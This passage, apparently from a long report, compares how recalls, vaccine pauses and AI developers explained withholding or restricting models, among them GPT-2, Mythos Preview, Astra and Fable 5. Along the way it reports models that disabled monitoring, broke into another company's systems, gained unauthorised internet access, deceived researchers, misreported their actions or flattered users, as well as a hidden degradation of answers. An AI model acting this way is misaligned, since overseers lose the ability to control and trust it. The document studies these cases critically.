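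The agencies said they paused vaccinations at once so they would have time to warn doctors that heparin, a drug often used to treat clots, could make this kind worse. They also announced a public meeting of expert advisers for the next day. On 23 April, after the advisers voted ten to four in favour, the agencies allowed vaccinations to resume with a warning about the clots. By then they had confirmed 15 cases in almost 8 million doses.

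The original statement called the clots "extremely rare" and said the pause was "out of an abundance of caution". Article 36 bars very similar phrases from recall notices. The difference makes sense because a company recalling a heater wants nobody to use it again, whereas the health agencies thought people might need this vaccine within weeks and wanted them to keep taking the other two in the meantime.

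Surveys suggest that most people accepted the decision. In an Axios-Ipsos poll taken during the pause, nearly nine in ten of those who had heard about it called it responsible. But the share of Americans who considered the vaccine safe fell from 52 percent shortly before the announcement to 37 percent shortly after, according to the polling company YouGov. Later that month KFF, a health research organisation, found that 46 percent were confident in its safety, compared with 69 percent for each of the two other vaccines in use. About a fifth of unvaccinated adults told KFF that the news had changed their mind about getting vaccinated.

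The effect on total uptake is harder to establish. Daily vaccinations in the US peaked at about the time of the pause and then declined, and some commentators blamed the pause. But the paused vaccine accounted for less than 5 percent of the doses given by then, and many of the people most eager to be vaccinated already had been. In KFF's surveys, the share of adults who had received a dose or wanted one as soon as possible rose from 61 percent in March to 64 percent in April. That makes a general collapse in confidence unlikely, although the share might have risen faster without the pause.

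These figures don't measure the effect of the explanation. Everyone who heard about the pause could also hear the reasons, so there was no comparison group of Americans who knew only that the vaccine was no longer available. Without being told about brain clots, people might have been calmer, or they might have imagined something worse.

### Accepting a pause and accepting the product

*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that comes closer to separating these effects. More than 13,000 Americans and Danes were given different descriptions of a new vaccine. Some descriptions were vague and reassuring, while others gave specific information that was either favourable or unfavourable.

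People who read an open account of a vaccine's drawbacks were less willing to take it, but they trusted the health authorities more than people who read a vague account. The vague account did not make people more willing to take the vaccine, and it left them with less trust and more belief in conspiracy theories.

The experiment tested descriptions of a vaccine, not announcements of a pause, and it measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they actually do. It still helps make sense of the April 2021 polls, because revealing a danger can make people think well of an authority and also avoid the product. Researchers could therefore judge the same explanation a success or a failure, depending on whether they measured only trust in the regulator or only willingness to take the vaccine.

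A customer may agree that the company was right to pause the coding model because it switched off its monitoring, and refuse to use the model when it returns for the same reason. The stronger the reason for the pause, the more evidence the company needs to persuade people to use the model again. It could repeat the same test on the corrected model and publish the results, as Samsung eventually published tests of its batteries. The vaccine agencies had a harder task because they could not remove the side effect and had to argue that the benefits were greater than the risk.

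A company that wants the model to sell well in May therefore has a motive to play down the danger in March. Petersen and colleagues' results suggest that playing it down would reduce trust in the company and win it few customers.

### Where AI differs from a battery or a vaccine

A fault in an AI model can be harder to demonstrate than a fault in a phone. A burnt phone is easy to photograph, and an engineer can cut open its battery and find the bad weld. An AI model's fault may appear only with certain instructions, and even the developer may not know what in the model causes it. The evidence for a pause may also concern something that has not happened yet, such as help with a cyberattack, whereas batteries fail in public often enough to show that a recall is justified.

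Outsiders also lose access to the evidence more easily. A journalist could buy a second-hand Note 7 and take it apart, but once a developer switches off a model on its own computers, nobody else can test whether the stated fault was real. People then have to rely more on the published reasons than they do in most recalls, unless the developer lets someone examine the model in private.

The other large difference is that a developer can often impose the remedy remotely. Samsung needed owners to post back their phones, whereas Cruise could change the software in its own fleet. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers is in Cruise's position. It doesn't need words like "kill" and "explode" to get customers to act, so much of the research on recall letters is of little use to it.

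This removes the practical pressure that led to rules like Article 36, so the company gains less from explaining itself well. Customers have more to lose, because they can't choose to keep using the product carefully, as a quarter of the European owners did. Verizon's objection to the charging update also applies here, since a customer may need the model for something urgent on the day it stops.

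A model that people have downloaded is more like the recalled hair dryer already in someone's home. The developer can stop offering new copies, just as shops can clear their shelves, but for copies already in use it faces the much lower response rates of consumer product recalls. It can then do little beyond explaining the danger clearly, offering a safe replacement and finding a messenger whom users trust.

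## AI developers that held back models or paused training

When a developer holds back an unreleased model, customers don't lose anything they were already using. The developer can do this without explaining why, and outsiders may never notice a pause in training. But an explanation can still affect whether people believe the developer's next warning, and whether rivals also hold back or build a similar model.

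### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI introduced GPT-2, a language model trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text to predict the next word. It could write several coherent paragraphs from a short prompt. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that OpenAI would not release the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". The company was worried about misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and faked social media posts. It published a technical paper, samples of the model's writing and a much smaller version for researchers to try. It also admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right, and that other researchers could reproduce its work.

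Newspaper headlines recast OpenAI's explanation as a claim that the model might be "too dangerous to release", and some researchers accused the company of hype. Anima Anandkumar, then head of machine-learning research at Nvidia, complained that OpenAI was spreading fear and making its results harder to reproduce. The full model was the best evidence of the danger, so researchers could not properly check OpenAI's reason for withholding it. They could test the small version, but finding it harmless would show little about a model twelve times its size.

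The decision also had defenders. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* responded to the objection that Photoshop had long made fakery possible. It argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never depended so much on social media for the truth.

In May OpenAI changed its plan to what it called a "staged release", according to MIT Technology Review. It published increasingly large versions over several months, starting with the one at 8 percent of full size, followed by one at roughly a quarter. Meanwhile it let selected research institutions study the full model, which gave outsiders some ability to check OpenAI's reason for withholding it from the public.

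*How to Share Dangerous AI* summarizes the report that OpenAI published that August. The partners confirmed that people could find GPT-2's output as credible as *New York Times* articles, and that the output was very hard to detect. But OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions already available, and it planned to release the full model within months unless the smaller versions caused harm.

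By then OpenAI knew of five other groups that had reproduced the complete model. This was the simplest form of circumvention, and it limited how long the intervention could last. However, some of those groups chose to release their own copies in stages. Nobody could have stopped them from publishing at once, so OpenAI's reasons may have persuaded them. They may also have wanted to avoid criticism, but that would still mean OpenAI had changed what other researchers expected of each other.

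OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, and the wave of machine-written fake news that some people had feared did not follow. Many people now remember GPT-2 as a false alarm. Little harm appeared even after the full release, which weakens the usual defence of a precaution, that nobody sees the harm it prevents. "False alarm" is a less fair description of OpenAI's explanation, which was tentative and came to include a condition that the company kept. The intervention did well on most measures, but it probably still reduced OpenAI's credibility somewhat, since people remember "too dangerous to release" more easily than the doubts the company expressed.

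### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic limited a far more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected partners. Anthropic called it "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting flaws in existing software, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The company formed a consortium, Project Glasswing, which included Amazon Web Services, to strengthen existing code before others had similar tools. It also published a 244-page model card describing the model's abilities and risks, the first it had published for a model it was not selling.

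The best argument for the decision is that it gives defenders a head start. A model that finds software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, but an attacker needs only one flaw that still works, while a defender has to find many, repair them and get the repairs onto millions of machines. If everyone receives the model on the same day, attackers can start that day and defenders are months behind. This reason was more specific than the one OpenAI gave in 2019, and it also suggested roughly how long the restriction would need to last.

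Anthropic's own condition for ending the restriction was somewhat different. Willison, an independent software developer, quoted the company as saying that it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available, but eventually wanted customers to have models of the same class. It first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it intended to try them on a less risky model. Outsiders could check whether those safeguards appeared, but could not tell how well they had to work.

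Willison called the restriction bad news for people like him who were not trusted partners, but wrote, "I can live with that." He thought the security risks were credible and the extra time was a reasonable trade-off. This is only one person's opinion, but it is more informative than acceptance from someone the restriction didn't affect, because he wanted the model and didn't get it.

Publicity and computing cost are the rival explanations for the restriction on Mythos Preview. The stated reason, protecting the world's software, was flattering to Anthropic. The company could also publish test results in which the model beat every competitor, while ordinary customers had no access and so could not report that it was disappointing. Large models are also expensive to run. If Anthropic didn't have enough computer chips to serve everyone, it had to ration access, and protecting software sounds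 like a better reason than a chip shortage.

These explanations don't exclude the official one, because a company can have a good safety reason and also enjoy the attention. Anthropic's next release helps somewhat to separate them. In June it released Fable 5 to the public but kept Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model, for vetted partners. The two versions should cost about the same to run, so a chip shortage doesn't explain why Anthropic released only the version with more safeguards to the public, but the safety reason does. Anthropic may have had more chips by June than in April, however, so cost could still have influenced the earlier decision. The publicity explanation is harder to test, since almost anything the company did would have attracted attention.

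### OpenAI's delay of Astra and its training pauses

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was slowing work on Astra, an unreleased model. It had made the decision the night before, after several days of internal tests. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explained that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in the company's Preparedness Framework, a policy it first published in December 2023.

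A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow down until it had suitable safeguards.

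OpenAI gave no test scores in that first announcement. It promised that government agencies and selected AI safety organisations would test the model, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules. Axios suggested in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities.

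OpenAI attributed the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which it disclosed on 18 August, to the tests of Astra and to an incident in which its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yet it told reporters on the same day that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In its own post, OpenAI wrote that it had stopped some research work immediately after the incident. Both accounts can be true if the incident prompted the emergency measures and the company had wider reasons for the permanent ones. Still, a suspicious reader will notice that the statement to reporters made the company look less at fault.

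OpenAI was fairly open about the drawbacks of the changes. It wrote that they were very expensive and delayed its research, and estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. If staff who receive a serious alert cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are now expected to pause the activity. The company also disclosed that its earlier monitoring had not covered all training and other runs in which models used tools. Fairness theory predicts that this kind of honesty can backfire, because readers learn that OpenAI could have acted sooner.

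Some politicians concluded that developers needed outside control. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report reproduced by Rep. Lieu's office, describes US lawmakers stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill after security incidents at several companies. They were reacting to the incidents at least as much as to OpenAI's explanation. But a company that publishes its reasons for a pause also gives evidence to people who think it shouldn't be making that decision itself.

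OpenAI delayed Astra for only 27 days. *Path to Astra* describes how the company combined automated tests with expert judgement, and sets out the risks that remained. On 1 September OpenAI announced that only a small group of testers would get the strongest hacking features (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, first to organisations in a restricted programme and then to paying customers. By then it had formally classified Astra as Critical (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

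The ending condition was that OpenAI be satisfied with the safeguards around Astra, which OpenAI judged for itself. Astra did not have to become less capable. Someone who had read only the August news that Astra might be critically dangerous could reasonably have been puzzled to see it on sale in September, when the danger had been confirmed.

OpenAI paused again that month. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. The company explained the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. It resumed its most advanced training without a live internet connection. This condition is easier to understand than "more evidence of alignment", because a training system either has a connection or doesn't. An outsider would still need access to the system to check.

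### Anthropic's delayed disclosure

In August Anthropic cited its guardrails as a reason it did not need to pause. On 1 September it disclosed that it had paused some of its own work too. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that after three incidents in which its models took unauthorised actions during tests, Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly halted its own. It also suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks.

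Anthropic said it paused training to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the closed environments in which it tests models. Most of the training had resumed by the time of the announcement. Some high-risk environments stayed closed until staff reviewed them by hand or updated the monitoring tools.

The two statements may both be true. Anthropic had denied that increasingly capable models made a pause necessary, and it paused because of specific incidents. But readers in August could not have known about that distinction, and those who took Anthropic's comment as a sign that its own training was running normally had reason to feel misled two weeks later.

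The September account did describe steps that held back Anthropic's own product work. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work. Anthropic also arranged an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. At the same time, it called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" that would let the whole industry slow down together. A cynic might think Anthropic wanted to slow its rivals too, although the same mechanism would also slow Anthropic.

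### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quoted the same phrase. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, which drew on a *Wall Street Journal* report. In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks.

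The phrase "the bar" implies that OpenAI measured the model against a standard, but the public learned neither the standard nor the model's score. The company's concerns about "scope and authorisation", and about how accurately the model reported its actions, were also hard to interpret without examples.

Academics nevertheless welcomed the decision the next day in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, a collection of quotations for journalists. Fazl Barez, of the University of Oxford, called it great news that companies would stop a release when safety tests fell short. But he pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly defined its terms, so he had to guess that staying in scope meant pursuing a task without crossing the limits set for it. He wanted a way to find out how companies made such decisions, and independent oversight so that the decisions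 didn't depend on a company's voluntary process.

Andrea Baronchelli, of City St George's, University of London, found it strange that anyone would debate OpenAI's decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He also noted that outsiders could not tell from the published information how likely this model was to cause harm. A carmaker recalling cars in the US would have to describe the defect and give a dated history of the evidence, but OpenAI had sold nothing and had no such obligation.

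Denis Newman-Griffis, of the University of Sheffield, was more doubtful about the industry's intentions. He called the decision a welcome but small step, and said that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see". He wanted governments to set enforceable limits.

These experts accepted the outcome but questioned the procedure. Their praise isn't evidence that the explanation worked, because a researcher who already thinks AI companies release models too quickly will be glad when a company withholds one, whatever reason it gives.

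Barez also pointed out that a developer can train a model until it passes the test it failed, without fixing whatever caused the failure. He wanted evidence that the improvement held beyond that test. An ending condition that promises release "when it passes the test" is easy to check but may be too easy to satisfy. The developer could let an outside group write new tests and keep them secret until the corrected model is ready.

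A day after OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price* (Wheatley, 2026) described a much cheaper sibling model that OpenAI offered. The company may therefore have given up little by cancelling the expensive model, but a company with purely commercial reasons would be unlikely to tell the world that its model had deceived its own researchers.

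### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced its most powerful model on 30 September in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) and initially gave only vetted cybersecurity experts access. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the company's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach". The stated danger was that hackers would misuse the model, according to *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Hürriyet Daily News). Google also gave the US government early access and planned to collect testers' feedback before releasing the model more widely.

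Google said who would get the model next but not when. Kanchwala reported in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* that paying software developers and subscribers to Google's most expensive plan would get it before the general public. On 13 October, after only 13 days, Kavukcuoglu announced that the model was available to everyone.

Google published much more supporting evidence than OpenAI did for GPT-6.1 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages, with separate sections on independent testing for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, for hacking, and for harmful manipulation. But Google's condition for a wider release was vague, because it didn't specify what testers would have had to report for the model to stay restricted in late October.

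To outsiders, a 13-day safety delay looks much like an ordinary preview for favoured customers. The announcement also came a day after technology executives, including Google's Sundar Pichai, signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police the risks of their own systems. Google may have restricted Argon out of real concern, to show that voluntary measures work, or for both reasons. The delay does little to show which, because Google would have given up little by waiting 13 days, whatever its motive.

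### The cases compared

| Case | Stated reason | Evidence released | Outside check | Ending condition | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Fake news, spam and impersonation | Paper, samples and smaller versions | Research partners studied the full model | Full release unless smaller versions caused harm | Charges of hype, some support, and copies by other groups |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | 244-page model card | Partners could use it on real software | Safeguards that block the most dangerous outputs | Willison found the risk credible, while sceptics pointed to publicity and cost |
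| OpenAI's delay of Astra and August pause | Possible "Critical" hacking ability, and a security incident | Definition of the threshold, then a fuller account before release | Tests by government and safety groups promised | Safeguards that satisfied OpenAI | Lawmakers sought more control over developers |
| Anthropic's pauses, disclosed in September | Unauthorised actions by models during tests | Account of the incidents and of what stopped | Review by METR planned | Manual review or better monitoring | Axios contrasted it with Anthropic's earlier position |
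| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | "Didn't quite meet the bar" for safety | Brief description of the faults | None described | None given | Experts welcomed it but wanted to know how OpenAI had decided |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | Misuse by hackers | Long safety report | Independent testing in several areas | Comments from early testers | General release after 13 days |

Developers that gave fuller explanations did not clearly face less suspicion. OpenAI explained at length why it held back GPT-2, including its doubts, and was accused of hype. Anthropic published 244 pages about Mythos Preview, and some people still suspected it wanted publicity. The experts quoted above praised the explanation for GPT-6.1 Astra, the least detailed in the table, but asked for more information.

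What the reason implies about the model may matter more than the length of the explanation. A developer that says its model writes too convincingly, or is too good at finding flaws, is warning people but also advertising the model's abilities. Admitting that the model lied to its developer is bad publicity for a product that people are supposed to trust with their files and accounts. This fits the prediction that people doubt reasons that suit the decision-maker. It also means that a developer with a true but flattering reason starts at a disadvantage that a longer explanation can't remove.

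In 2019 a dangerous language model was mostly hypothetical. By September 2026 several companies had admitted that their models had broken into systems or ignored limits, so experts had good reason to believe in the danger before OpenAI explained anything. The friendlier reception of GPT-6.1's cancellation may be due more to those incidents than to the announcement.

### Signs that made a reason believable

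A threshold set in advance makes it harder for a developer to invent a convenient excuse for holding back a model. When OpenAI defined "Critical" in a public policy, it could not have known which model would reach that threshold or whether the timing would be awkward, so the reason for delaying Astra was at least partly outside its control. But OpenAI also wrote the policy, ran the tests, judged the results and could revise the policy afterwards, which it announced in August that it would do. A threshold protects a developer from suspicion best when someone else decides whether the model has crossed it.

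Visible cost is a sign of sincerity because a company that doesn't believe its own warning has little reason to lose money over it. Moving 150 engineers away from new products costs more than postponing a launch by 13 days. But outsiders mostly had to take the costs on trust. OpenAI reported its two-week training pause after it had ended, and many readers learned of GPT-6.1 Astra's planned launch and its cancellation at the same time. Nobody outside could easily establish how much money either decision lost. Cost also doesn't fully reveal the motive, since cancelling a model costs a company the same whether it does so because the model works badly or because it is dangerous.

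Outside checks address both problems, but they need to cover the company's reasons for pausing as well as the model's abilities. GPT-2's research partners could confirm that its writing was convincing, and Google's outside testers could examine what Argon could do, but neither test shows whether the company paused for the reason it gave. To judge that, a reviewer would need to see internal messages, the options managers considered and the results they had when they decided. Barez asked for something closer to this when he wanted to know how OpenAI had reached its decision.

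These reactions can't show how much the explanations affected acceptance. They come from only a handful of cases at three companies, which chose both when to intervene and how much to explain. Nobody surveyed the same customers before and after each announcement. The recorded reactions also come from people who had a reason to comment. A developer annoyed about losing access may write a post, and an academic may answer a press office's questions, which in Barez's case included "Do you welcome this move by OpenAI?" Thousands of customers who read the news without much concern and kept using an older model left no record of their reaction.

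Models that developers shelved without explanation would be the obvious comparison, but the public rarely hears of them. Anthropic's pauses come closest, because some of its training stopped for weeks before it told anyone. Nobody protested then, since nobody outside the company knew and no customer lost anything. Staying silent about a training pause carries little risk for a company, unlike staying silent about a weakened product, at least until someone asks whether it has paused.

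## AI features restricted or withdrawn after release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and faced protests within hours, because readers of the model's system card had found a restriction that would be invisible to users.

### One hidden limit among several visible ones

Most of Fable 5's limits were visible to users. Automated filters called classifiers checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on Fable's answers). When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a message about the switch. Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

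The hidden limit covered the development of advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing the chips they run on. In the original card, which Willison (2026) quoted, Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. Anthropic listed three methods: changing the user's prompt, steering the model's internal calculations, and making small adjustments to the model.

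Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. A figure of about 5 percent also circulated, but it refers to the visible limits. Anthropic said in a launch post, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, that more than 95 percent of Fable sessions involved no switch to Opus. Anthropic removed the 0.03 percent estimate from the revised card it published on 11 June.

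Anthropic disclosed the restriction on page 13 of the system card, but even journalists who covered the story misunderstood it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, wrote that Fable had been passing these requests to a less capable model. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* made the same mistake and added that the documentation did not mention the restriction. Anthropic had technically given notice, but many of the people who needed it either missed it or got an inaccurate account.

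### Why Anthropic hid it

According to the card, Anthropic set the limit because it worried about helping other developers build AI systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards, although it was unsure how serious this danger was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but the people most likely to cause trouble were also the most likely to ignore the ban.

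Anthropic did not explain why it had hidden the safeguard until it reversed the decision, in a statement to developers that Willison (2026) reproduced. It said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust and takes longer to build. A hidden one could be narrower, it said, which let the company release the model quickly and interfere with very few harmless requests.

Anthropic hid the limit partly to inconvenience fewer people. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the LessWrong review of the card, accepted this as the company's real reasoning but argued that hiding the limit had the opposite effect. A hidden limit that affects 0.03 percent of requests can make a much larger share of users wonder whether it affected theirs.

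Suppose a model gives a bad answer 5 percent of the time by accident, and its developer deliberately weakens another 0.03 percent of answers. In 10,000 answers, that makes 500 accidental failures and three deliberate ones. If the developer sends a message with each restricted answer, three people are annoyed and the other 500 know their bad answer was an ordinary mistake. Without the message, all 503 can suspect sabotage. AI researchers would have more reason to suspect it than other users, because the restricted requests were concentrated in their field.

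According to the LessWrong review, many people on Twitter also doubted the estimate, confidently claiming that the true rate must be much higher than 0.03 percent. Anthropic couldn't easily prove them wrong, because the affected answers looked like any others, so nobody outside the company could count them.

### Secrecy and the restriction itself

The protests were about both the restriction and its secrecy. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds openly available models and writes Interconnects, objected mainly to the secrecy. He thought Anthropic was within its power to impose the visible cybersecurity and biology filters, and consistent in doing so, though he found them frustrating. But he called a model that becomes less intelligent without his knowledge "categorically misaligned". He asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier for AI research as well, which it did two days later.

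Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, also called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade research answers without telling the user. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that other critics feared academics would be unable to test the model properly or use it for public-interest research.

Two critics raised other objections that an on-screen message does not address. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power, Goldman reported. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead work on an AI scientist at Anthropic, complained that the policy would hold back people applying AI to cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

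| Complaint | What making the limit visible did |
|---|---|
| Users could not tell whether Fable had weakened an answer | Answered it for new requests |
| Customers could pay for deliberately poor work without knowing | Answered it for new requests, since they can now take the job elsewhere |
| Researchers could not measure the model fairly | Mostly answered it, because testers can separate Fable's answers from Opus's |
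| Anthropic was protecting itself from competitors | Did not answer it |
| Anthropic could use abilities that it denied to others | Did not answer it |
| The limit would hinder useful research | Did not answer it, and may have made it worse, because a visible filter catches more harmless requests |

The complaint about competition was the hardest to answer. Ball wrote that the secret policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Anthropic then added a national-security reason, telling Fortune that the US and its allies have an edge in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that the safeguards would stop adversaries from using Claude to erode it. All the reasons may be true, but one that appears only after a protest looks like an afterthought, even if the company had it in mind from the start.

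The card also contained a contradiction. Anthropic had assessed the risk that its models might undermine research at other AI developers on their own initiative, and considered it worth monitoring. Yet it had deliberately built a safeguard that secretly made the model worse at such research.

### The reversal

On 10 June, a day after the release, Anthropic announced that it would make the limit visible. It said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 would answer flagged requests and the user would see which model had replied. Developers who connect their own software to Claude would get a refusal that gave the general type of reason, unless they chose to have another model answer automatically.

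Anthropic kept the restriction and warned that its classifiers might block more harmless requests by mistake. Many people who had objected to the secrecy still preferred the new limit, which was disclosed openly but was probably broader. According to the LessWrong review, openly blocking ten times as many requests would cause less disruption than secretly weakening the answers to a few.

Outsiders could now measure at least part of how much the limits reduced performance. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes testers who compared tasks that Fable had completed alone with tasks in which Opus had supplied some or all of the response. On Terminal-Bench, a test of programming tasks, Anthropic reported that Fable scored 84.3 percent, with Opus taking over partway through 20.9 percent of attempts, while the less restricted Mythos 5 scored 88 percent. If the limit had been hidden, a tester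 would have seen a lower score and blamed the model.

But the change applied only to future answers. In the statement that Willison reproduced, Anthropic did not offer to identify answers it had already weakened. Lambert added a note to his article on 11 June praising the quick change, but wrote that it "does not fully address the trust that has been broken". The LessWrong reviewer considered the matter mostly solved. He gave the speed of the reversal an A+ but the explanation a B-, because he wanted Anthropic to take more responsibility for how the mistake happened.

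Some of the distrust predated Fable. Goldman recalls that developers had complained earlier in 2026 that quiet changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had made it worse. In Rousseau and Tijoriwala's study, nurses similarly judged management's explanation by their existing relationship with the hospital.

Ending the secrecy did not satisfy people who disliked the restriction itself. Willison welcomed the change but added that dropping the whole category of refusals would have been much better. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, compared the limit to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build rival applications, and objected to it even if users were notified. Critics quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* still suspected that Anthropic wanted to avoid helping its competitors. It is impossible to know whether these complaints would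 have faded, because a government order took Fable away from everyone on 12 June.

### A larger limit that caused less anger

Fable's biology filter is a useful comparison because Anthropic disclosed it from the start and it was far more intrusive. The day after the release, a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable "What is protein?" and the filter redirected the question to Opus.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) said the company had intentionally blocked almost all biology queries at launch rather than delay the whole model by weeks or months. It explained that dangerous and useful research can look identical. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the toxic parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. A filter that blocks every question about toxins would also block work like this.

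Anthropic had by then rewritten the filter's rules with help from outside experts, and in its tests the new version switched models about 85 percent less often for biology. Questions about symptoms or lab results would usually get through the filter, but those about virology, toxicology or molecular design would not. Fable was therefore still unsuitable for professional biologists, and the company promised them a separate route for vetted users.

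People also complained about the visible filters. Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic, called them "a little too trigger-happy". But the hidden limit caused much more outrage even though it affected a far smaller share of requests, which suggests that openness mattered a good deal. The two limits differed in other ways, though. The hidden one fell on AI researchers, who are unusually likely to read system cards and have large audiences online. It also protected Anthropic's commercial position, which blocking questions about toxins does not. If the company had secretly weakened answers about snake venom, fewer people might have noticed, and more of those who did might have accepted safety as the reason.

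### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini produced images of racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War and of American founding fathers who were not white. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people on 22 February. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, explained in a blog post that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, without allowing for requests where a range was plainly wrong. He said the model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

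Google's explanation was prompt and unflattering to the company, and anyone who had seen the pictures could check it, so critics had little reason to suspect that the stated fault was an excuse. But Google also confirmed in it that it had tuned the model for diversity, which many critics considered political. They could accept that the pictures of soldiers were a mistake and still object to the aim behind the tuning.

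Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell more than 4 percent the following Monday. The fall reflects investors' worries about Google's AI products and is weak evidence of how users felt about the pause. Most of the public anger was about the pictures, and stopping them gave critics part of what they wanted.

Google was less reliable about when the pause would end. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in late February that he hoped to restore the feature within a few weeks. Google began bringing it back in late August, first for paying subscribers. A company gains more credibility by saying that a feature will stay off until it passes certain tests than by giving an estimate that turns out to be wrong by five months. Google did keep the feature off for six months, though, and brought it back with a new image model.

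### Two accounts of a flattering chatbot

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. Users posted examples of it praising terrible ideas. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April and published its first explanation the next day. The company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback from users and had not fully considered how their use of ChatGPT changes over time.

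That account was true but vague. A second, on 2 May, described the mistake in much more detail. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People tend to reward agreement, so the new signal weakened the existing one that had kept flattery in check. The model did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The checks before release included no specific test for flattery.

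Under fairness theory, the second account should have made people angrier, because it revealed that staff had a warning. It also included commitments that outsiders could check later updates against. OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release and would announce even small updates more openly. The first account gave readers no such commitments.

It is unclear whether either account increased acceptance. Few people wanted the flattering version back, so the rollback would probably have been popular even without an explanation. The second account was useful mainly to other developers, who could learn from it that training on user ratings may make a model flatter people, and that good results in a user trial can hide the problem.

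### The retirement of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. It presented GPT-5 as a better model that made choosing between models unnecessary. Ordinary users had no warning. Many protested under the hashtag "keep4o", and within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that paying subscribers would be able to use GPT-4o again. He later promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

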